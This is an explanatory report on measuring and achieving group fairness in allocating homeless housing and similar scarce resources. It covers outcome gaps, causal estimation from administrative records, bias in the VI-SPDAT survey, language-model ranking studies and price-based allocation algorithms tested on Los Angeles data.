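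The difference between two groups' rates is the same size whether we count harm or its absence, but it can change for reasons unrelated to the groups' relative positions. In a hypothetical example from *Race and Mortality Revisited*, lowering the pass mark of a test narrows the gap in pass rates between two groups from 17 percentage points to 8, although nobody's score has changed. The overall level of an outcome also limits how large the difference can be. If two groups of equal size have an average harm rate of 5%, their rates cannot differ by more than 10 points. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) examined how the gap between rich and poor in child deaths and health care varied with the overall level in 43 developing countries, in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*. Their results are a reason to compare gaps only alongside the overall rates.

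### More than two groups

With more than two groups, an agency has to decide what to compare each group with. Harper and colleagues give an example in which four groups of equal size have smoking rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%, and the third group's rate then rises to 40%. Relative inequality rises by 11% if we compare each group with the one that smokes least, but falls by 7% if we compare each group with the average. It falls in the second case because the groups' average distance from the overall rate stays at 12.5 points while the overall rate rises. An agency that used the average could therefore report progress because smoking had increased.

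The agency must also decide whether a small group counts as much as a large one. Harper and colleagues compared life expectancy across more than 3,000 American counties in 1969–1973 and 1999–2003. Inequality between counties rose by 21% on a measure that weighted counties equally, but fell by 10% on one that weighted them by population. The two measures also differ in other ways, but the weighting matters because without it, each resident of a county of 20,000 people counts 500 times as much as each resident of Los Angeles County.

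### Improvement and regret

Outcome parity compares the results people end up with. An agency could instead compare how much better off each group is than it might have been, or how far each group falls short of the best result it could have had. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat and colleagues define four such measures for agencies that offer several services.

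Suppose a household has a 50% chance of staying out of homelessness after emergency shelter, 60% after rapid re-housing and 75% after transitional housing, and the agency gives it rapid re-housing. Its chance under the service it receives is u = 60%, its chance under the worst service for that household is u_min = 50%, and its chance under the best is u_max = 75%.

| Measure | Definition | This household | Better result |
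|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | u − u_min | 10 points | Higher |
| Regret | u_max − u | 15 points | Lower |
| Gain | u / u_min | 1.2 | Higher |
| Shortfall | u / u_max | 0.8 | Higher |

An allocation is fair by one of these measures if the average is the same in every group. Improvement is measured from each person's worst option, which is not always receiving no help. In the lending model, if a loan would harm someone, the loan is that person's worst option and a refusal counts as an improvement. Improvement can therefore never be negative, even for someone who is worse off with a service than without help.

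Adding a household's improvement and regret cancels out the service it received:

(u − u_min) + (u_max − u) = u_max − u_min

The right side is the household's maximum possible gain in percentage points, which no allocation can change. Averaging over each group and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives:

difference in improvement + difference in regret = difference in maximum possible gain

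By Theorem 1, improvement and regret can both be equal across groups only if the groups have the same average maximum gain. Otherwise, if an allocation equalises one measure, the groups will differ in the other by the full difference in their average maximum gains.

In the example where a resource halves risk, the maximum gain is 20 points in A and 10 in B. The table shows the outcomes for each group of 1,000 people as A receives more of the resource. The allocations in the last two rows exceed the agency's 300 units.

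| Units to A / B | Harm rate, A / B | Average improvement in points, A / B | Average regret in points, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 200 | 38% / 18% | 2 / 2 | 18 / 8 |
| 150 / 150 | 37% / 18.5% | 3 / 1.5 | 17 / 8.5 |
| 300 / 0 | 34% / 20% | 6 / 0 | 14 / 10 |
| 500 / 0 | 30% / 20% | 10 / 0 | 10 / 10 |
| 1,000 / 0 | 20% / 20% | 20 / 0 | 0 / 10 |

Equal improvement requires giving B twice as many units as A, although A has twice the risk. Equal regret requires giving A 500 units and B none, and equal harm rates require giving A 1,000 and B none. With 300 units, any split that gives A more than 100 favours A if we compare improvement and B if we compare regret.

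Theorem 2 shows that this contradiction can arise whenever two conditions hold. One group must have a higher average maximum gain, and each group must be favoured by some allocation when outcomes are measured by improvement. At least one allocation then favours the group with more to gain if measured by improvement, but the other group if measured by regret. To prove this, Mashiat and colleagues take two policies that favour different groups by improvement. They split the population at random, divide the services in proportion, and apply one policy to each part. By varying the size of the parts, an agency can produce any difference in improvement between those of the two policies, including one that is above zero but smaller than the difference in maximum gain. By Theorem 1, the rest of the difference in maximum gain appears as greater regret in the same group.

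### When the measures are ratios

Theorem 3 covers a similar conflict between gain and shortfall in a simplified population with two types of household, which differ in the ratio of their worst result to their best. For example, compared with the worst service, the best service might double the chance of success for one type but raise it by only a quarter for the other. If every household's chance is 1.1 times what it would be with the worst service, gain is equal, but the first type reaches 55% of its best possible result and the second reaches 88%. Two groups can therefore have equal gain and equal shortfall only if they contain the same proportions of each type.

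Theorem 4 shows that improvement and gain can also conflict, because improvement is a difference and gain is a ratio. It again uses two types of household, now with different chances of success under their worst service. Raising these chances from 20% to 30% for one type and from 40% to 50% for the other gives both an improvement of 10 points, but their gains are 1.5 and 1.25. If the groups contain different proportions of the two types, an allocation can equalise both measures only by giving everyone their worst service. Theorems 1 and 2 hold for any number of places in each service, whereas Theorems 3 and 4 depend on these simplified populations.

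The measures do not always conflict. Mashiat and colleagues simulated 3,000 applicants for three services with 1,000 places each. In one simulation, two groups had the same average results under every service, but individual results varied more in one group. The allocation with the best total outcome gave 65% of the more varied group their best service, compared with 46% of the other group, because it prioritised people with unusually large gains. The more varied group did better on all four measures.

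### Homeless households with and without children

Mashiat and colleagues tested whether the contradictions arise in practice by applying the measures to predicted outcomes for 3,375 households that entered a regional homeless system between 2007 and 2014. The predictions cover returns to the system within two years, and rely on the assumption that the records include every important factor that influenced both the service a household received and what happened afterwards.

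The average maximum gain was 7 percentage points for the 2,533 households without children and 4 points for the 842 with children. Equal improvement would therefore leave a 3-point difference in regret. Transitional housing, which lasts up to two years and comes with intensive support, was the best option for 85% of households without children but only 16% of those with children. Rapid re-housing, which lasted six months, was the best option for 67% of households with children.

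The services that households actually received favoured those without children by 1.3 points on improvement, but those with children by 1.6 points on regret. These two gaps add up to the 3-point difference in maximum gain, apart from rounding. The same allocation favoured Black men over white men by 2 points on improvement, but favoured white men by 0.9 points on regret.

These gaps are small because the three services had similar estimated results for most households. Even so, an official could truthfully say either that the system favoured families or that it did not.

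### Recipients or whole groups

The Los Angeles homelessness authority's committee was concerned that, among people who had received supportive housing, Black people returned to homelessness more often. In *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Tang and colleagues instead estimated outcomes for everyone who had taken the city's vulnerability survey in 2018 and 2019, including people who never got housing. By this measure, no minority group had a lower rate of good outcomes than white people under the city's historical allocation.

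These findings can both be true because recipients are a small part of each group. If s is the share served:

group's harm rate = s × (rate among recipients) + (1 − s) × (rate among everyone else)

Suppose an agency serves 10% of each of two groups, A and B. Among recipients, 25% in A and 18% in B return to homelessness. Among everyone else, the rates are 40% in A and 40.8% in B. Both groups then have an overall rate of 38.5%, because the 0.8-point difference among people who received nothing offsets the 7-point gap among recipients.

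About 9% of people in the data Tang and colleagues used to design their policies received supportive housing. A 7-point gap among those recipients, roughly what the California Policy Lab's figures imply, would therefore add only about 0.6 points to the overall gap. Slightly better results for Black people elsewhere in the system could offset that.

Differences in method could also contribute. The committee counted returns within a year among people who had left supportive housing. Tang and colleagues followed people for two years and counted any later use of emergency shelters, street outreach or safe havens, which are a type of basic shelter. They also used modelled outcomes, and the models were less accurate for supportive housing, where there were fewer cases to train on. Their one-sided test checked only whether minority groups did worse than white people, so it would not detect a gap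 between two minority groups.

The choice of group and outcome can reverse the result. In the study by Schachner, Schmidt and Painter, Black adults returned more often than white adults even after a shelter stay. That study counted returns to a wider range of services and followed some people for much longer.

Comparing only recipients can also penalise an agency for helping people at high risk. Mashiat and colleagues note that US federal policy calls for homeless services to serve the most vulnerable, but measures effectiveness by how many of the people served return to homelessness. If one group's recipients start at higher risk, an agency could equalise the groups' return rates by choosing lower-risk people from that group. This would not make the housing more effective or help the people the agency turned away.

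### Which harm, and over what period

Two groups can have equal rates of one harm and unequal rates of another. Tang and colleagues count an outcome as good if the records show no return to homelessness. Somebody who dies or goes to prison without using a shelter again would count as a success. If this happens more often in one group, the data will make that group's outcomes look better than they are.

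The length of follow-up matters most when help is temporary. If an agency pays rent for six months, the programme might achieve outcome parity at the end of that period, with 5% of recipients in each group homeless. Two years later, the rates could be 30% in one group and 15% in the other, because more people in the second group found jobs or could borrow from relatives.

Longer follow-up leaves fewer people with complete records. Tang and colleagues chose two years as a compromise and left out anyone whose two years ran past the end of the data. Counting these people as successes would have made the results look better, since some may have become homeless later.

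A wrong move-in date can create false returns to homelessness. Case managers in Los Angeles often entered an early estimate of when someone would move into supportive housing and never corrected it, so people appeared in shelter records soon after they had supposedly moved in. To account for this, Tang and colleagues started counting the two years 100 days after the recorded date. Without such a correction, a group that waited longer to move in would seem to return to homelessness more often. But the 100-day adjustment could also hide some real early returns, and it would not fully correct the comparison if one group's delays were much longer.

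Official definitions of an outcome also set a time limit. *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024*, from the National Center for Health Statistics, counts deaths during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end if the pregnancy or its management caused or aggravated the fatal condition. A programme that prevented deaths three months after birth could save lives without changing this rate or the racial gap in it.

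### Choosing a measure

A difference in percentage points is useful for deciding how to spend a budget, because multiplying it by a group's size gives the number of additional people harmed. A ratio is better for noticing a rare harm that falls mainly on one group. In 2024, the maternal death rate was 44.8 per 100,000 live births for Black women and 14.2 for white women, according to NCHS. The difference is only 0.03 percentage points, but the Black rate is more than three times the white rate, which is a strong reason to look for a cause.

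An agency that aims to remove an existing gap needs to compare final outcomes, since equal improvement would leave the gap unchanged. Improvement is more suitable for judging one programme's contribution, because its staff did not create the groups' baseline risks. But if some services do harm, the agency should measure improvement against what would happen without help. Regret can show that a group keeps missing the services that suit it best, but it is a poor measure of need, because a group that no service helps much will have little regret however badly its members fare.

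An agency can use results among recipients to check the quality of a service, ideally after adjusting for the risk they faced beforehand. To judge who should receive the service, it also has to look at results for the people it left out. The follow-up period should match how long the programme is meant to help, so an agency that offers permanent housing needs to know what happens after the first year.

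*Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* notes that many studies still report only ratios, although reviews usually recommend reporting differences as well. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* warns that it is easy to present whichever measure supports a chosen conclusion. An agency can make this harder by publishing its choice of measure, population and follow-up period before it sees the results.

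## Estimating baseline risk and benefit from real records

An agency can check allocation parity by counting the people in each group who received the resource, but it has to estimate outcomes under a policy it has never tried.

A randomised trial would give good estimates of average outcomes with and without the resource, but *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* points out that withholding housing from people in danger may be unethical and that a trial could take years. Tang and colleagues therefore used existing records on 63,764 people whom the Los Angeles system assessed between 2015 and 2019.

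### Three ways to estimate the missing outcomes

Suppose an agency has records on 1,000 people in one group, half at high risk and half at low risk. It served 80% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people.

| | People | Harms | Harm rate | Weight per person | Weighted people | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, served | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.25 | 500 | 150 |
| Low-risk, served | 100 | 10 | 10% | 5 | 500 | 50 |
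| High-risk, not served | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5 | 500 | 300 |
| Low-risk, not served | 400 | 80 | 20% | 1.25 | 500 | 100 |

The resource lowered risk by 30 percentage points for high-risk people and 10 for low-risk people, an average of 20. Comparing the harm rate among the people served (26%) with the rate among everyone else (28%) gives a reduction of only 2 points. This understates the benefit because most of the people served were at high risk to begin with.

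An outcome model uses each person's recorded characteristics to predict their probability of harm with and without the resource. In the example, the only characteristic is risk level, so the predictions are the harm rates in the table. Averaging them over all 1,000 people gives a harm rate of 20% if everybody were served and 40% if nobody were. Real records contain dozens of characteristics, and few people share the same combination, so researchers have to assume how the characteristics relate to the outcome. If that assumption is wrong, the predictions may be wrong too.

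Weighting makes the people who were served resemble the whole group. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they got. A low-risk person had a 20% chance of being served, so each low-risk person who was served counts as five people. The weighted harm rates are 20% with the resource and 40% without it, which again gives an average benefit of 20 percentage points.

The same method can evaluate a policy that the agency has never used. Suppose the agency considers serving all 500 high-risk people and no one else. Researchers keep only the 400 high-risk people who were served and the 400 low-risk people who were not, because the new policy would have treated them the same way. After weighting, these 800 people represent all 1,000, with 250 harms. The estimated harm rate is therefore 25%, compared with 27% under the old policy. Repeating the calculation for a second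 group and subtracting one rate from the other gives the estimated outcome gap.

A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. It starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses weighting to correct their errors:

harm rate if everyone were served = average of { ĥ(Xᵢ) + Aᵢ / p(Xᵢ) × [Hᵢ − ĥ(Xᵢ)] }

Here Xᵢ stands for person i's recorded characteristics, and Hᵢ equals 1 if the person suffered the harm and 0 if not. ĥ is the predicted probability of harm with the resource, and p is the estimated probability of being served.

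Suppose a poor outcome model ignores risk level and predicts a 26% chance of harm for everyone who is served. The high-risk people served had 16 more harms than the model predicts, which count as 20 after weighting, and the low-risk people served had 16 fewer, which count as 80. The net correction is −60 per 1,000 people, or −6 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 26% to the correct 20%.

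The estimate is also right if the outcome model is correct but the probabilities of being served are wrong. If both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong too. If researchers used the poor outcome model and assumed that everyone had a 50% chance of being served, the errors would cancel and the estimate would stay at 26%.

Tang and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, where they knew every outcome. Allocation policies based on a badly specified outcome model generally fell short of the best possible results, even with a lot of data. Weighting and doubly robust estimates improved the policies, but the size of the improvement depended on how well the researchers had modelled people's chances of being served.

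### How the assumptions fail in social services

All three methods assume that the records include everything that influenced both who received the resource and what happened to people afterwards. Tang and colleagues think this assumption is probably reasonable in Los Angeles, because case managers set priorities using the VI-SPDAT survey, which covers a wide range of vulnerabilities.

Staff interviews in The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) give reasons to doubt the scores. One manager described a terminally ill cancer patient who might have scored too low because they had not been homeless long. In such cases, staff argue for the client directly with the homelessness authority. Another employee said some case managers were known for giving all their clients the top score of 17.

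Housing will look less effective than it is if staff push hardest for people in greater danger than the records suggest, and more effective than it is if they favour people who are easier to house. The estimated outcome gap could also be wrong if staff do either more for one group than another. A doubly robust estimate does not solve the problem, because both of its models rely on the same incomplete records.

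The methods also assume that every kind of person had some chance of each treatment. Eligibility rules can make this false. If a building accepts only veterans over 55, its records contain no evidence about how a younger civilian would fare there. Estimates can also be unreliable when the chance is very small. If the agency in the example had served only 1% of low-risk people, the estimate of how all 500 would fare if served would depend on five people. One more harm among those five would raise the estimated harm rate by 20 percentage points.

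Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, encountered this problem in records on homeless young people from 16 American communities. In their simulations, estimates based on weighting alone became inaccurate when the smallest chance of receiving a service fell below 5%. In the real records, some kinds of people had received only some of the services. When someone's estimated chance of receiving a service was below 0.1%, the researchers kept the existing policy for that person instead of searching for a better one. This avoids guesswork, but the analysis cannot show whether these people would benefit from a service they almost never get.

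Rahmattalabi and colleagues estimated the rate of stable exit from homelessness under each policy using an outcome model, a doubly robust estimate and a method that groups people by estimated benefit. For each policy, the three estimates differed by no more than 3 percentage points. This suggests that the choice of method mattered little, but all three use the same records and could share the same bias. The records also do not show which providers combined housing with treatment for substance use, so the estimates apply to the mixture of services that people received in the past.

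### What even a perfect trial cannot reveal

Random assignment prevents unmeasured causes from biasing the estimates, so a large enough trial can estimate average outcomes for each kind of person. These averages are enough to predict whether a policy would achieve outcome parity, but not to check whether people who would benefit have the same chance of receiving the resource in every group. Elzayn and colleagues' definition of fairness would require that equal chance if the "candidates" were the people who would benefit.

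Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, call people "responders" if they would have a good outcome only with the resource, and "anti-responders" if they would have one only without it. Everyone else would have the same outcome either way. Since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the resource, no trial can reveal who belongs to which type.

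Suppose that 40% of people in a trial have a good outcome with the resource and 30% without it. The trial would give these results if 10% of people were responders and the resource harmed nobody, but also if 40% were responders and 30% were anti-responders.

If we assume that the resource never harms anyone, the average benefit equals the proportion of responders. In the notation used earlier, the share of a group's responders that a policy serves is then:

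s(g) × b(g) / m(g)

This is the share of the group served, multiplied by the average benefit among the people served and divided by the average benefit across the whole group. The assumption may be reasonable for job training but would be a poor one for loans.

Kallus and Zhou also show how wrong the answer could be if the resource harms some people. Suppose a policy serves half of group A and half of group B, and the average benefit among the people served is 20 percentage points in both groups. Among those not served, it would be 5 points in A and 10 in B. If the resource harms nobody, the policy reaches 80% of responders in A and 67% in B. If it could harm up to 5% of people of any given type, the policy reaches between 67% and 83% of responders in A and between 57% and 71% in B, and a larger trial would not narrow these ranges. Responders in A might therefore be anywhere from 26 points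 more likely to be served than those in B to 5 points less likely.

They applied the method to a French trial of help for job-seekers, using data on about 7,950 people randomly assigned to either a public programme or a comparison group. The programme raised employment by only about 2 percentage points, so there may have been few responders, and the ranges were wide. If places went to the people with the largest predicted benefits, responders aged 26 and over could be up to 10 percentage points less likely to get a place than younger responders. There was little or no gap by nationality or gender.

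### When errors differ between groups

An outcome model can be accurate on average but too optimistic about one group and too pessimistic about another. A policy might then appear to equalise outcomes when it does not. Tang and colleagues checked for this by comparing predicted with recorded outcomes by race. The models were about equally accurate for Black, Hispanic and white people, but the remaining category was too small to judge.

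This kind of check cannot detect a problem with the recorded outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicts patients' future healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they are. But Black patients have less access to care, so their care costs less than that of equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

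An algorithm could predict costs perfectly and still have this bias. If one patient costs $10,000 a year and an equally ill patient who sees doctors less often costs $6,000, ranking them by accurately predicted cost puts the first patient ahead for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures don't measure how much the help would improve patients' health.

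The VI-SPDAT has a similar weakness because some of its questions are about contact with services. For instance, a person can gain a point for taking an ambulance at least four times in the past six months, but someone equally ill who avoids ambulances would not. The Markup analysed more than 130,000 surveys from the Los Angeles area and found that white people were consistently more likely to score in the highest-priority range. The table gives the results for 2021.

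| Age | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 67% | 56% | 46% |
| 25 and over | 39% | 35% | 33% |

Dennis Culhane, a social policy researcher, told The Markup that Black people may be more reluctant to describe their history with doctors or the police. Chantel Jones, a Black woman, at first scored too low for housing. She later disclosed more about her drinking and mental health to a case manager she trusted, received a higher score and eventually moved into a flat. If one group discloses less, people with the same score do not face the same risk, and conditional allocation parity based on that score will favour the group that discloses more.

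The gap in scores could also reflect a real difference in vulnerability, but the findings of Schachner and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues conflict on whether Black people in Los Angeles have worse outcomes than white people. The survey may also predict risk poorly for everyone. Culhane compared its predictions of death, hospital admission and imprisonment to flipping a coin.

OrgCode, one of the two organisations that created the survey, announced in 2020 that it would phase out support, partly because of concerns about race. In early 2023 the Los Angeles homelessness authority planned to stop using the survey but was still developing a replacement with university researchers. The authority has since revised the survey and, according to Johnston and colleagues, no longer uses scores to decide who comes first. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the original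 survey as "now-disfavored" in homeless services.

Records of returns to homelessness miss people who do not re-enrol in a service, so they can also contain errors that differ by group. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups become homeless again, and 90% of those people re-enrol in group A but only 60% do in group B. The recorded rates of return would be 36% for A and 24% for B. If an agency moved housing from B to A to close this 12-point gap, it would create a real difference in returns to homelessness.

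Rahmattalabi and colleagues reduced one source of error by counting a death or imprisonment as a bad outcome when the records listed it as the reason for leaving. To find people who never contact the system again, an agency would have to follow up directly with a sample of former clients from every group.

### Language models as assessors of need

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested whether language models could decide who should get transitional housing first. They used survey answers from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had sought homeless services in St. Louis. They showed two small models about 40% of the possible pairs of households in each category. For each pair, the model chose which household should get the housing, and an algorithm turned these choices into a ranking.

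When the researchers repeated the procedure with the same model, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. A household's priority could therefore depend heavily on which run the agency used. The correlation with rankings by VI-SPDAT score was between −0.20 and 0.22. This weak agreement does not prove the models were wrong, because the VI-SPDAT has its own faults and the prompt asked which household to prioritise, not which was more vulnerable.

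Pokharel and colleagues also compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions about who received intensive help, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, one model about 0.62 and the other about 0.52. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than chance. To test whether a model had found the people at greatest risk, researchers would have to compare its rankings with what later happened to people who received no help, rather than with caseworkers' decisions.

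In a separate test, the researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of household profiles. When shown only predictions of whether each household would return to homelessness, seven of the eight tended to assign the more intensive help to the household at lower risk.

The 2026 study looked at whether models' choices contradicted each other. If a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, no ranking can satisfy all three choices. The study's measure of consistency is:

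1 − (number of such loops) / (largest possible number of loops)

Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models on the St. Louis households and on emergency hospital patients. Llama's choices were the most consistent by this measure on all four datasets. Qwen produced the most similar rankings across runs, but its individual choices contradicted each other most often on three of the four datasets. A model can therefore produce a stable ranking from contradictory judgements. Neither test would detect a model consistently biased against one group.

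The ranking experiments used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which the researchers could run on their own computers to keep the records confidential. Much more capable models are now available and may give more consistent rankings.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models, including larger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 600 invented requests for money. The applicants' names suggested their race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants scored 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than white applicants. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian applicants placed slightly lower than white applicants.

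The models also divided $10,000 among several applicants. When the requests differed only in the applicants' names, most models nearly always gave everyone the same amount. When the applicants' circumstances differed too, the average gap between the amounts given to white applicants and to applicants of other races rose from $36 to $121. A test that varies only the names could therefore make a model look fairer than it would be in practice.

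The reason for needing help mattered much more than race. Applicants whose problems had outside causes, such as being laid off, received an average of $469 more than applicants whose problems came from their own choices, who in turn received $691 more than those with a stigmatised problem such as alcoholism. The VI-SPDAT, by contrast, counts risky behaviour such as sharing needles as a sign of vulnerability. If addiction is more common in one group, a model that gives less to people with addictions could widen the outcome gap even if it ignores race.

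## Algorithms that allocate for equal outcomes

Once an agency has estimated how people would fare with and without each resource, a computer can search for the allocation that gives the best overall results while meeting a fairness requirement. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* develops a method for Los Angeles, where people and vacancies arrive continuously and staff do not want to leave homes empty while they wait to match a large batch.

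### Prices and queues

Let y(x, t) be the estimated probability of a good outcome for a person with recorded characteristics x who receives resource t, where t = 0 means no housing. Without a fairness requirement, the aim is to make the average of y(x, t) across everyone as high as possible with the available supply. A fairness requirement adds one of two constraints for every pair of groups g and h:

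allocation: (share of g receiving t) − (share of h receiving t) ≤ δ, for every t

outcomes: (average of y(x, t) in g) − (average of y(x, t) in h) ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest gap the agency will tolerate. Each pair appears in both orders, so the constraint limits the gap in either direction.

The unconstrained problem has a simple solution. Each resource has a price, measured in percentage points of good outcomes, and each person joins the queue for the option with the highest value of:

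y(x, t) − price(t)

The price reflects what somebody else could have gained from the same unit. If there are three flats for five people who would gain 40, 35, 30, 20 and 10 points, any price between 20 and 30 sends the three who would gain most to the queue. "No housing" has a price of zero, so a person joins no queue if each resource would help them by less than its price. Tang and colleagues calculate the prices from past records and the expected supply. When a unit becomes available, it goes to the first person in its queue.

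Two people with the same recorded characteristics always join the same queue, which makes decisions easier to explain. Tang and colleagues prove that the average outcome approaches the best achievable as the number of records grows, if the estimates of y approach the truth. The proof does not cover the fairness constraints, which hold in the records used to set the prices but may fail for people who arrive later.

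### How each constraint changes the decision

An allocation constraint changes the price for each group:

y(x, t) − price(t) − adjustment(g, t)

If a group would otherwise receive too little of a resource, its adjustment is negative, which makes the resource cheaper for its members. An outcome constraint leaves the price alone and rescales the group's estimated outcomes:

weight(g) × y(x, t) − price(t)

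A group with poor outcomes gets a weight above 1, so an improvement for one of its members counts for more.

Suppose Ana, in group A, has a 30% chance of a good outcome without housing and 50% with it. Ben, in group B, has a 50% chance without housing and 80% with it. The price of housing is 25 points, and the groups are the same size. Under the allocation constraint, the adjustment is −8 points for A and +8 for B. Under the outcome constraint, the weights are 1.3 and 0.7. In practice, adding a constraint would also change the price, but the table uses 25 throughout.

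| Rule | Ana: no housing / housing | Ben: no housing / housing | Who joins the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 30 / 50 − 25 = 25 | 50 / 80 − 25 = 55 | Ben |
| Allocation | 30 / 50 − 17 = 33 | 50 / 80 − 33 = 47 | Ana |
| Outcomes | 39 / 65 − 25 = 40 | 35 / 56 − 25 = 31 | Ana |

With only one resource, both constraints set a different minimum benefit for each group. Under the allocation constraint, members of A join the queue if housing would help them by more than 17 points, and members of B if it would help them by more than 33. Under the outcome constraint, the minimums are about 19 for A and about 36 for B. Smaller groups get larger adjustments, so if A were a fifth of the population, its adjustment would be four times B's.

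The two constraints fail in different ways when the groups differ greatly. If an allocation constraint pushes A's benefit threshold below zero, people whom the resource would slightly harm become eligible for it. An outcome constraint cannot do this to A, but it can push B's weight below zero. This would cause levelling down, because nobody in B would receive a resource that helps them, even if there were units to spare.

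Tang and colleagues also define one-sided versions, which they call minority priority. These require every minority group to do at least as well as white people, either in its rate of receiving each type of housing or in its outcomes. A minority group may do better by any amount, so these versions are not allocation parity or outcome parity.

### The Los Angeles test

The data cover 63,764 people. Tang and colleagues used data on people assessed from 2015 to 2017 to estimate outcomes and set prices, then tested the policies on those assessed in 2018 and 2019. There was enough rapid re-housing for 14.2% of people and enough supportive housing for 8.7%. A good outcome meant no recorded return to homelessness within two years.

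| Policy | Estimated good outcomes |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| Historical decisions | 59.46% |
| Cut-offs on the vulnerability score | 59.80% |
| Prices, no fairness constraint | 62.53% |
| Minority priority in allocation | 62.51% |
| Minority priority in outcomes | 62.53% |
| Allocation parity, δ = 1 point | 62.50% |
| Outcome parity, δ = 1 point | 62.52% |
| Perfect knowledge of arrivals and outcomes | 63.45% |

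The unconstrained policy improves on historical decisions by 3.07 points, or about 500 more people leaving homelessness each year. Johnston and colleagues showed policymakers a lower estimate of about 300 clients. If the housing supply was the same in the test years, the average benefit per person housed rises from roughly 23 points to 36. Part of the difference comes from information outside the vulnerability survey. Historical decisions tended to favour people with some form of work, while the new policy more often chose people with no known work.

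Nobody was housed under the new policies, so these results depend on models of what would have happened. Tang and colleagues scored the policies with a separate set of models, fitted to the whole dataset. But both sets of models use the same records, so they could share a bias. The five price-based policies differ by at most 3 people in 10,000, which is far too little to establish which policy is best. The test is better evidence that none of these constraints makes overall outcomes much worse.

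The overall averages also do not show how the policies treated each group. The unconstrained policy gave supportive housing to Black people at a slightly lower rate than to white people, and minority priority in allocation corrected this. The stricter allocation constraint gave Black people less of both kinds of housing than any other policy did. It kept the gaps between groups within a point in the training data but did not produce the smallest gaps in the test years.

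As a side effect, outcome parity gave far less housing to the "other" racial group, which includes Asian and Native American people, because the models predicted that they would do relatively well without it. This group made up only about 7% of the sample, and the models' predictions were least reliable for it. An agency could therefore deny housing to many people in this group because of a prediction error, and the overall rate of good outcomes would barely change.

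Tang and colleagues also simulated waiting times. People in a queue waited an average of 18 days for rapid re-housing and 30 for supportive housing, compared with historical averages of between 213 and 373 days. The waits were short partly because about three-quarters of people never joined a queue. Homes also stood empty for about as long, on average, as people in a queue waited.

### Why fairness cost so little

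The "price of fairness" here is the drop in good outcomes caused by adding a constraint. For minority priority in outcomes, it was zero to two decimal places, mainly because the constraint required little change. Minority groups already did at least as well as white people under both the historical decisions and the unconstrained policy.

The people at most risk also tended to gain most. Tang and colleagues report a 93% correlation between a person's estimated risk without housing and their estimated benefit from the most suitable resource. Choosing people by benefit therefore sent most of the housing to vulnerable people. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because a model that underestimates someone's chances without housing will overstate both their risk and their benefit.

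Small changes to an efficient allocation also generally reduce the total benefit only slightly. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and benefits in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 50 points. An agency with 400 units does the most good by serving everyone who would gain more than 40 points, 200 people in each group. The table shows what happens if the agency lowers the cut-off for A and raises it for B.

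| Cut-off, A / B | Units moved from B to A | Reduction in the outcome gap | Additional harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 / 41 | 20 | 1.6 points | 0.2 |
| 35 / 45 | 100 | 8 points | 5 |
| 30 / 50 | 200 | 16 points | 20 |

The first units moved go from people who would gain just over 40 points to people who would gain just under 40, so the total gain falls only slightly. Later moves involve larger differences, and closing ten times as much of the gap reduces the total gain by a hundred times as much.

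Outcome parity would therefore reduce the total benefit more in a city with a wide gap to close. The reduction would also be larger if the disadvantaged group gained less from the resource, since even the first units moved would then do noticeably less good. The Los Angeles result is therefore not a general estimate of how much benefit is lost by equalising outcomes.

### Giving more weight to people who are worse off

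An agency can also build its concern for disadvantaged people into the goal itself, instead of adding a constraint. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, examine a family of goals known as alpha fairness. If u is a person's welfare after the decision, the agency maximises:

Σ u^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or Σ log(u) when α = 1

When α is 0, this is total welfare. As α rises, a gain counts for more if it goes to someone who has little, and at the extreme only the worst-off person matters. With a fixed number of units, the best policy serves the people who would add most to this total.

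If welfare is the probability of a good outcome, Ben has priority over Ana when α is 0, because he would gain 30 percentage points and she would gain 20. When α is 1, priority depends on the proportional gain. Ana's chance rises by two-thirds and Ben's by three-fifths, so Ana has priority. The order switches when α is about 0.83.

This rule does not use group membership. Anybody with Ana's chances would come before anybody with Ben's, whatever their race. Differences between groups arise only because their members have different starting points and benefits.

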